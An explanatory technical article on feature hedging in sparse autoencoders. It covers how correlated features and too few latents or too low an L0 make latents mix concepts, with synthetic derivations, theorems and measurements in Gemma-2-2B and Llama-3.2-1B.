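# Feature hedging: how correlated features distort narrow sparse autoencoders

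## Sparse autoencoders and the claim about correlated features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, into separate concepts that a person can understand. In feature hedging, units that should each represent one concept also pick up parts of others. This happens when an SAE has too few units for the concepts in its data and those concepts tend to occur together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the term.

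### Neurons, directions and true features

For each token (a word or word fragment) that a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a unit that represents only one concept monosemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons in the residual stream,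 the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers often use, has a residual stream of 2,304 numbers. At most 2,304 directions in a space of that size can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If the model gives each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are present at once, it can store far more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them.

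Behind this lies an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a concept is a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts now present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, illustrate it with the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. In symbols,

$$a = \sum_i m_i f_i$$

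where $f_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $m_i$ is its strength, zero for nearly all concepts on any given input. The directions $f_i$ are the true features. Nobody has a list of them for a real language model. Only in synthetic data, where the researcher chooses the directions, can anyone compare what an SAE found with what was there.

The assumption that each concept is a single direction has known exceptions. Shi and colleagues list days, months and years, which some models represent as circles in two dimensions, and a counting task in which a model uses a curved surface. It is unclear how many "true features" such concepts have. The argument about hedging leaves these cases out and concerns what goes wrong even when every concept is a single direction.

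### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has a hidden layer of $L$ units, called latents, and $L$ is its width. It turns an activation $a$ into latent activations $z$, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which is the direction it detects, and one column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ adds the same vector to every reconstruction. If training succeeds, each latent's two directions match one true feature.

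The training data carry no labels, and nothing in the procedure mentions concepts. There is only a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, here the squared error (called the mean squared error, or MSE, when averaged). The second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The third, which some designs omit, keeps latents from going permanently dead. Researchers hope that if a dictionary can reconstruct activations from a few entries at a time, its entries will correspond to concepts. Early results were encouraging. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

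The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The true L0 is the average number of true features active on an input, and it is known only for synthetic data. SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low.

An L1 SAE uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and sets $\mathcal{S}$ to the L1 norm, the sum of the latent activations. This is easy to optimise, but it penalises the size of the activations as well as their number, so the SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a concept is present. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents. This count gives no gradient for training the thresholds, so the method uses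 an approximate one.

TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and zero the rest, instead of using a sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a variant that keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that more complex inputs can use more latents. One of the paper's SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch. Researchers set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, whereas with L1 and JumpReLU they set $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0 after training.

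### Feature absorption

Researchers already knew of one way in which these objectives produce misleading latents, called feature absorption. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, a latent appears to track "Cities in USA" because its strongest activations are all on American cities. Yet it does not fire on "New York" or "Detroit", where a latent for the particular city fires instead.

The idea goes back to Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that picked out words beginning with S fairly well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81) but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a component of "starts with S". Switching that latent off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if they first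 removed the "starts with S" component, so the missing concept had moved there. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. *A is for Absorption* was an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

The sparsity term causes this when features form a hierarchy. Let $f_p$ be the parent feature ("Cities in USA") and $f_c$ the child ("New York"). The child occurs only when the parent does, or $f_c \Rightarrow f_p$. On "New York" the activation is $f_p + f_c$, which a faithful SAE reconstructs with two latents. The SAE can reconstruct it just as perfectly with one if the child's latent outputs $f_p + f_c$ and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present.

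Shi and colleagues put the saving in a formula for an L1 SAE. Say the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$, and let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the parent's direction that the child's latent has taken over. The expected L1 norm is

$$p_{10} + (2 - \delta)\, p_{11}$$

while the reconstruction error is zero for every $\delta$. Nothing in the loss resists a move towards $\delta = 1$, full absorption. (The formula lets decoder columns grow. Where an SAE holds them to unit length, full absorption brings the cost on joint inputs down from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, which is still a saving.)

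### The hedging thesis

Absorption requires two latents, one for the parent feature and one for the child, while hedging arises when the SAE has room for only one of them.

When a sparse autoencoder has a single latent for two true features, $f_a$ and $f_b$, the latent is easiest to interpret if it matches one feature and ignores the other. Chanin and colleagues argue that if the features are correlated, training will not settle on such a latent, because one that mixes the two has a lower reconstruction loss. Intuitively, squared error penalizes large errors disproportionately, so adding a little of $f_b$ to a latent for $f_a$ reduces the large error whenever $f_b$ occurs, in exchange for small errors elsewhere. The latent includes a positive component of $f_b$ if the two features tend to occur together, and a negative component if they tend to occur separately.

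In a narrow SAE, the "Cities in USA" latent would thus contain traces of "New York" and of every other correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin and colleagues expect these traces to look like noise in each latent. The traces would make latents less useful for detecting concepts and for steering, where a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model does.

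The thesis applies when an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features and some of those features are correlated. Chanin and colleagues consider both conditions "almost certainly true" of SAEs for language models.

An SAE is "narrow" here if it has fewer latents than there are true features, even if it has many more latents than the activation has numbers. Common SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, for example, have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for 2,304 numbers. Even enormous SAEs seem to be narrow in this sense, because they miss concepts the model clearly has. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

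For the second condition, Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature in a language model to have some correlation with others. This is hard to doubt, since concepts that appear together in text tend to be active together in the network. The design of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, relies on the same assumption. Negative correlations are also common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "Harry Potter" and "French poetry", which seldom appear together. The two conditions do not determine how large the effect is. A feature that correlates only weakly with its neighbours may pick up very little of them, so the amount of hedging in real SAEs has to be measured.

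The work began as a project in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers in AI alignment with mentors. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso posted it on a web forum as research in progress in spring 2025, and the paper followed in May. Other groups had recently found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts and at steering, and the three suspected that hedging was one of the core reasons. In a revised abstract, they also concluded that an SAE's width is not a neutral setting.

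### How hedging differs from absorption

The two failures have different causes, but they are easy to confuse because both involve features that occur together and both leave a latent whose label doesn't match what it represents.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss term responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction (MSE) |
| Effect of width | Worse in wider SAEs | Worse in narrower SAEs |
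| Which features have latents | Both | Only one of the two |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected alike |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation, including hierarchy |

A hierarchy is a very strong correlation, so the same parent and child can produce either failure, depending on the SAE's width. If the SAE has two latents for "Cities in USA" and "New York", the parent's encoder gains a negative "New York" component, which stops the latent from firing on that city, while the parent's decoder has no "New York" component. If the SAE has only one latent, its encoder and decoder both gain a positive "New York" component.

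*HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, misses this symmetry and describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. It rules out hedging as an explanation of its results because the two directions agree closely in the latents it examined, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 would be identical). Under the original definition, this agreement is not evidence against hedging, because a hedged latent has the same wrong component in both directions, so they can still agree closely.

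Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small SAEs inside a large one, face the same tradeoff. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even an SAE with a latent for every true feature mixes correlated features if its L0 is below the true L0, and they regard this as a related effect. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post about precursors to these experiments, treats both hedging and this mixing as cases of an SAE with too few resources to reconstruct its input.

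Shi and colleagues question the assumption that a mixed latent is a mistake, arguing that this depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. A model may itself store two correlated concepts along one direction because they so often occur together, and an SAE that reproduced this would be describing the model correctly. Synthetic data avoids this ambiguity because the researcher defines the features separately. In a language model, a mixed latent could come from the SAE or from the model. Reconstruction error cannot distinguish the two cases, so doing so requires evidence about how the model itself represents the concepts.

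## Small models with known features

The simplest test of the hedging thesis uses synthetic data with two features and an SAE with one latent. In this case, a short calculation gives the best latent exactly.

### One latent for two features

Take a parent feature $f_1$ and a child $f_2$, perpendicular, of length 1, and with strength 1 whenever they are active. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_p$ and together with the child with probability $p_{pc}$. Otherwise the input is zero. The SAE has one latent and no biases, and it is tied, meaning that the latent detects and writes along the same unit direction $l$. The best $l$ lies in the plane of the two features, so it has the form

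$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent matches the parent exactly, and at 45 degrees it is an even mixture. The SAE reconstructs an input $a$ as $(l \cdot a)\,l$, which leaves a squared error of $\|a\|^2 - (l \cdot a)^2$. That is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent is alone and $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both features are present. The expected loss is therefore

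$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = p_p \sin^2\theta + p_{pc}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{pc}}{p_p}$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the child never occurs. For small angles, tilting the latent towards the child adds about $p_p\theta^2$ to the loss and removes about $2p_{pc}\theta$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the loss, however rare the child is.

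Chanin and colleagues plotted this loss for $p_p = 0.3$ and $p_{pc} = 0.1$. The formula gives a minimum at about 17 degrees, where the latent carries 0.30 of $f_2$ per unit of $f_1$. Compared with the correct latent, this one lowers the error on joint inputs from 1 to 0.45 and raises the error on the parent alone from 0 to 0.08, so the expected loss falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. If the two probabilities are swapped, the child is present in three quarters of the inputs that contain the parent, and the latent carries 0.85 of $f_2$, which is close to an even mixture. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 hardly moves either minimum.

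The forum version of the work expresses the same solution as a quadratic, $p_p\alpha^2 + (2p_{pc} - p_p)\alpha - p_{pc} = 0$. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the parent, but in the loss plots it is the weight on the child, so using a value from one in the other swaps the two weights.

### Training a single latent

SAEs used in practice have biases and separate encoder and decoder directions. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, each with a single latent, on two random perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was active on a quarter of the inputs, and they varied how the second feature's activity depended on the first's.

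| Relation | Chance of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is active | Chance of $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | $f_2$ in the trained latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | No |

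In the hierarchical run, the latent's cosine similarity with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $f_1$ in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula above gives 0.24 for these probabilities ($p_p = 0.2$, $p_{pc} = 0.05$), so it describes the trained SAE well even though it omits the biases.

An L1 penalty helps only when mixing makes the latent fire more often. This happens under positive correlation, because a latent that contains some $f_2$ also fires when $f_2$ appears alone. The mixing was clear with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and absent with 0.1. Under hierarchy, the penalty doesn't help because $f_2$ never appears alone, so mixing causes no extra firing. The penalty also fails for anti-correlated features, because a negative component causes no extra firing either.

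Adding a second latent cured both of the merely correlated cases. The SAE then recovered the two features perfectly, even with the weak penalty that had allowed mixing before. This is the best evidence that the shortage of latents, and not correlation by itself, is responsible. (In the hierarchical case a second latent leads to absorption instead.)

In the independent run, the latent was clean, but the decoder bias contained $f_2$ with a magnitude of 0.2, which equals the probability that $f_2$ is active. Adding 0.2 of $f_2$ to every reconstruction adds a small error on the 80% of inputs without the feature but reduces a larger one on the other 20%, so the average squared error in that direction falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues regard the bias as a feature that is always on, and therefore as a parent of every other feature. I expect $f_2$ in the bias to matter less for interpretation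 than a mixed latent, since researchers don't normally read the bias as a concept.

The paper does not derive the signs in the table, but a simple calculation accounts for them. Suppose the latent were a clean detector of $f_1$, with output 1 when $f_1$ is active and 0 otherwise. The best bias $b$ is then the average input when $f_1$ is absent, and the best decoder direction $d$ is the difference between the averages with and without $f_1$:

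$$b = P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)\, f_2$$

$$d = f_1 + \left[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)\right] f_2$$

The decoder's share of $f_2$ comes to 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for the four runs in order. The bias in the independent run comes to 0.2, as observed.

The calculation explains the signs better than the sizes. A real encoder also mixes the features, so the latent activates more strongly when both are present, and a larger share of $f_2$ in the decoder then reduces the squared error. Without a sparsity penalty, the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most, gives the lowest squared error. This direction contains about 0.25 of $f_2$ per unit of $f_1$ in the hierarchical run and 0.23 in the positively correlated one.

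*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. It assumes an idealised setting with no encoder, where latent activations can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "dog" but none for "labrador". Because labradors never occur without dogs, the optimal "dog" entry must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. A missing feature that varies widely while the existing entries are off can stay in the reconstruction error instead, and a stronger penalty loosens the constraint. This fits the hierarchical run, the independent run and the effect of the penalty under positive correlation. However, the conditions are not sufficient for optimality, and a trained SAE may not meet them because its encoder adds constraints.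 They also don't cover TopK or BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

### Mixing at full width when L0 is too low

Having enough latents does not prevent distortion if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026) with SAEs that had one latent for every true feature. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs.

Their smallest model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. With L0 set to 2, the SAE recovered all five. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out poor initialization as the cause of any errors. Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive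 component of $f_0$, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative.

Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and with the distance below the true L0, and there was none at zero correlation. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents were so deformed that the researchers could no longer match them to features. When the researchers repeated the test with slightly overlapping directions, as in superposition, they saw the same pattern with more noise.

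A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. An L0 that is too low therefore seems to damage more latents than one that is too high.

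An SAE also recovers less well from an L0 that is too low than from one that is too high. In another test on this model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training and ended at the correct value. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

The researchers also looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure without knowing the true features. When many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike, so the researchers computed $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, and JumpReLU SAEs showed broadly the same pattern.

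Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then combined the two shortages by giving an SAE 25 latents for the same 50 features. Ideally, an SAE this narrow would learn the 25 most common features. On average 7.6 of those are active at once, so they took 7.6 as the right L0. SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, but even these latents contained components of the 25 features that had no latent of their own. Tuning L0 removes the mixing caused by a wrong L0 but not the hedging caused by insufficient width.

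### Why the usual comparison rejects a correct SAE

Because the features in the 50-feature model were known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could build the correct SAE by hand and compare it with a trained one at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE, whose latents mixed features, had an MSE of 2.73, lower than the correct SAE's 4.88.

This is a problem for how researchers usually compare SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with lower error at the same L0. In the 50-feature model, the correct SAE has higher error wherever L0 is below 11. In that range, a new training method that found the true features would look worse than existing ones.

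The reversal occurs because the correct dictionary cannot make up for a missing latent. On an input with eleven active features and only five latents allowed, it reconstructs five features and loses the other six. A mixed dictionary partly recovers those six through their correlations with the first five. A narrow dictionary has the same problem. In the one-latent example, the wrong latent had a lower loss (0.07) than the right one (0.10).

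These plots are still a fair measure of reconstruction. But they are reliable evidence about features only when L0 is high enough and the SAE is wide enough, and nobody knows either threshold for a language model.

### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove two theorems about low L0. Theorem F.1 concerns two perpendicular features and a tied SAE with two latents and no biases, in which only one latent may fire on each input. The features occur alone with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and together with probability $P_{12}$. If $P_{12}$ is above zero, the SAE with the lowest expected MSE has mixed latents.

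The proof holds the second latent at $f_2$ and tilts the first towards it. Inputs with only $f_2$ have zero loss because the second latent reconstructs them. With equal feature strengths, the remaining loss is $P_1\sin^2\theta + P_{12}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$, the same as for an SAE with one latent. The two match because an SAE that may use only one latent per input reconstructs joint inputs no better than an SAE that has only one. In the paper's worked example, with $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$, the correct latents have a loss of 0.4, and giving the first latent weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two features lowers it to about 0.154.

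Theorem F.2 extends this to any number of perpendicular features, again with a tied SAE, no biases and one latent per feature. The activation function is TopK, and feature strengths vary continuously, so that ties don't matter. Call it event $A$ when latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is active, but latent $j$ misses the cut. If $A$ ever happens, the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the loss. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $f_j$ to latent $i$ changes the expected loss at the rate

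$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. Any input with more than $k$ active features is enough to make $A$ possible. Training therefore moves away from the correct solution even when it starts there, as it did in the five-feature experiment.

The theorems and the experiments disagree in two ways, and one is the sign of the mixing. Both strengths are positive whenever $A$ occurs, so the rate above is always negative, and the loss always falls as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing for every pair and does not explain the negative components that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed. They remark that for anti-correlated features the loss falls in the negative direction, which would match those components but contradicts the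 theorem.

Both theorems assume only that features sometimes occur together. Independent features do so by chance, so the theorems predict mixing between them, but the five-feature experiment showed none at zero correlation.

Differences in set-up probably account for both. The trained SAEs had biases, and the SAEs in the theorems do not. In the single-latent run with independent features, $f_1$ occurred alone on 20% of inputs, $f_2$ alone on 15% and both on 5%. For a tied latent without biases, the earlier derivation gives $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.05 / (0.20 - 0.15) = 2$, so the latent should carry 0.62 of $f_2$. The trained latent carried none, because the bias had taken up the average amount of $f_2$. That left only departures from the average to reconstruct. A latent for $f_1$ helps with those only if the two features are correlated, and the sign of the correlation determines the sign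 of the mixing.

The selection rule also differs. TopK keeps the strongest latents for each input, so a strong feature $i$ can push out latent $j$. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so whether latent $j$ stays active depends mainly on its own strength. If the features are independent, losing $j$ therefore barely depends on whether $i$ is present. This explanation is my inference. Training the five-feature model without biases, and with TopK instead of BatchTopK, would test it.

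### Theory for wide SAEs

Other theoretical work on SAEs mostly avoids the conditions that cause hedging. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tied SAEs without biases, but assumed independent features and at least as many latents as features. They found that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Features with overlapping directions partly cancel each other, so the SAE underestimates some and misses others. This is a different problem from hedging, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the argument about narrow SAEs. Their exception for extremely sparse features is consistent with that argument, because when two features almost never occur together, $p_{pc}$ is close to zero and the SAE gains almost nothing from mixing them.

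Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also leave out biases and assume very sparse features. They approximate the loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature, which excludes the inputs with several active features that cause hedging. They show that an SAE with enough latents can bring this approximate loss to zero without recovering any true feature. Training can also get stuck at a worse solution, in which one latent responds to two features while another is dead. The 50-feature SAE with the correct width and L0 did find the right features, but these results mean that those two settings alone don't guarantee it.

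## Measurements in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they can't check an SAE's latents against them. Chanin and colleagues instead tested a consequence of hedging. Suppose an SAE has no latent for some feature and has mixed that feature into the latents for related ones. If the SAE then gains a latent for the feature, further training should remove the feature from the old latents, because they no longer have to represent it. Their decoder directions should therefore shift along the direction of the new latent.

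The test uses the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

### Growing a small SAE

The first trial used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through the model. The researchers started with 64 latents and added 64 more after every 37.5 million training tokens, up to 512. They continued training the SAE at each width through the same 600 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. They chose an L1 SAE because a TopK SAE would have required choosing a new $k$ at every width.

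After each addition, they measured how much of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the subspace spanned by the 64 new latents. About 40–50% of it did, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The random figure is close to the expected 2.8%, since 64 directions span 64 of the space's 2,304 dimensions. The new latents' share fell as the SAE grew, as expected if wider SAEs hedge less.

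### Hedging degree

The paper turned this test into a metric called hedging degree, written $h$. It takes five steps:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents.
2. Make two copies, and add $N$ randomly initialized latents to one of them.
3. Train both copies on the same additional tokens. The copy without new latents is the control, since its latents also move during this time.
4. Scale every decoder direction to length 1. For each original latent $i$, subtract its direction in the control from its direction in the extended SAE. Call the difference $\delta_i$.
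5. Measure the length of the part of $\delta_i$ that lies in the subspace of the new latents, subtract the same quantity for $N$ random directions, and average over the original latents.

In symbols,

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ project onto the two subspaces. Chanin and colleagues count any value above zero as more hedging than noise would produce.

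The experiments used SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Each SAE trained on 250 million tokens, then on another 250 million after 64 latents were added.

| What varied | Range | Effect on hedging degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | 128 to 65,536 latents | Far higher in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below; never zero |
| L0 | About 5 to 200 | Somewhat higher at very low L0 in BatchTopK SAEs |
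| Layer | Early to late | Small |
| SAE type | L1 and BatchTopK | Higher in BatchTopK |

Chanin and colleagues suggest that BatchTopK SAEs hedge more because they lack the L1 penalty, which removed some mixing of positively correlated features in the synthetic runs. But the learning rates also differed, at 0.0003 for BatchTopK and 0.00007 for L1, so the BatchTopK latents may have moved further. Hedging degree, unlike the percentages from the growing SAE, depends on the length of the shift, so a longer shift can raise it even if the same share lies along the new latents.

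$h$ also depends on $N$. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, $h$ rose until $N$ reached about 250. It can't keep rising, because 2,304 independent directions span the whole space, so at that point the new latents and the random directions capture the same amount. The researchers chose $N = 64$ because it is small relative to 2,304 but large enough to average out the peculiarities of single latents.

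### What a shift along new latents can show

A standard result from regression explains why the shift should occur. Suppose the old latents' activations stay fixed and only the decoder adjusts to minimize squared error. The decoder directions are then regression coefficients, and leaving out the new latents changes them in a known way:

$$d_i^{\,\text{without}} = d_i^{\,\text{with}} + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\, d_j$$

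Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of new latent $j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the weight on old latent $i$ in the best linear prediction of latent $j$'s activation from the old latents. Statisticians call this shift omitted-variable bias. In this idealized case, the shift lies entirely in the new latents' subspace. In a real SAE the encoder also changes, so a share of 40–50% is consistent with the same mechanism.

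This is a good reason to believe that hedging occurs in language-model SAEs. However, the formula holds for any new latent whose activation the old latents help predict, whether or not the new latent matches a true feature. The test therefore can't settle the objection that the model itself may store two correlated concepts along one direction.

The random baseline is also too easy to beat, because a language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. New latents learn directions in which the reconstruction error is large, and each update to an old decoder direction is a weighted sum of reconstruction errors. The new latents and the updates therefore favor the same parts of the space, even if the old and new latents are unrelated. If the shifts and the new latents all lay within the same 150 dimensions, 64 unrelated directions would capture about 43% of the shift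 (64/150). The control SAE removes the drift that both copies share, but the copies can also drift apart for reasons unrelated to missing features, and that drift would favor the same directions.

Random vectors with the same covariance as the reconstruction errors would make a stricter baseline. An even better test would use the sign of the change in each old latent, because under hedging, an old latent should lose a positive component of a positively correlated feature and a negative component of an anti-correlated one. Hedging degree uses only lengths, so it counts movement towards a new latent the same as movement away from it.

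These problems matter most for the finding that no SAE reached zero. At large widths $h$ is small, and a weak baseline could leave a small positive value without any hedging. The problems less easily explain the steep rise below 4,096 latents, but adding the same number of latents to every SAE also makes widths hard to compare. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 increases its width by half, while adding them to one with 65,536 increases it by 0.1%. In the wide SAE, the new latents probably also represent rarer features, since the common ones already have latents. An old latent could contain traces of thousands of missing features and still change very little when 64 of them get latents. Hedging degree measures only how much mixing the next $N$ latents remove, so it may understate the mixing in wide SAEs.

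The metric also takes a lot of compute, because each value requires training two SAEs further. Chanin and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with testing no SAE wider than 65,536 latents and no model larger than Gemma-2-2B.

### A case study and the decoder bias

To see what a shift looks like, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, again at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The new latent responded to CSS files (which set the appearance of web pages) in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component of the new latent's direction was latent 3094, which responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking CSS files.

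They regard "rel" as a parent feature because a page can also use it to link other kinds of files. The example provides evidence for hedging that the averages can't, because the selection rule didn't require the two latents to have related meanings. But it is a single case, chosen as the most extreme of 8,192, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical latent changes.

The researchers also looked in the decoder bias for a sign of hedging that takes less compute to measure. In the synthetic runs, the bias came to include features that had no latent. If this happens in language models, the bias should get shorter as an SAE gains latents. They repeatedly doubled the width of the growing SAE until it had about 131,000 latents. The bias shrank at first, but it began to grow again at a width of roughly 2,000 to 4,000, close to the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream. Their best guess, which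 they said was very uncertain, was that removing thousands of small components from the bias eventually resembles adding thousands of random vectors, whose sum gets longer as their number increases.

In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, the bias at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B generally gets shorter as the width increases from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The bias of the growing SAE, by contrast, started getting longer at a width well below this range. Gemma Scope SAEs with a low L0 also have much shorter biases, especially at large widths, and the researchers had no explanation for this. Bias length is therefore not currently a usable measure of hedging.

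### Encoder-decoder similarity in Pythia-160m

*HiPACE* contains the only apparent evidence that hedging is slight. It examined an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small research model. For each of 50 word families, such as fruit and its kinds, it took the latent that was most often the strongest and computed a "hedge score" of $1 - |\cos|$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the latent's encoder and decoder directions. The median score was 0.014 and the highest was 0.41.

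The two reported medians are inconsistent. The cosines were all positive, with a median of 0.94, which implies a median score of 0.06. Both the reported median score and the implied one would count as low, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

The bigger problem is that the score can't detect hedging, because hedging affects the encoder and decoder directions alike. The mixed latent from the synthetic hierarchical run would score close to 0, the same as a perfect latent. By contrast, a parent latent with absorption, whose encoder points along $f_p - f_c$ and whose decoder points along $f_p$, has a cosine of 0.71 and a score of 0.29. The result from Pythia-160m is therefore almost no evidence of how much hedging there is.

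### Finding the right L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the other kind of mixing, which occurs when L0 is too low. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, using 500 million tokens for each. For every SAE they computed $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in the synthetic models. They also measured sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a labelled concept. For this they used more than 100 tasks from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

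In Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0, so the position of the minimum was not very informative. In both models, the curve had an elbow, the point just before the sharp rise, at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing performance peaked at about the same L0.

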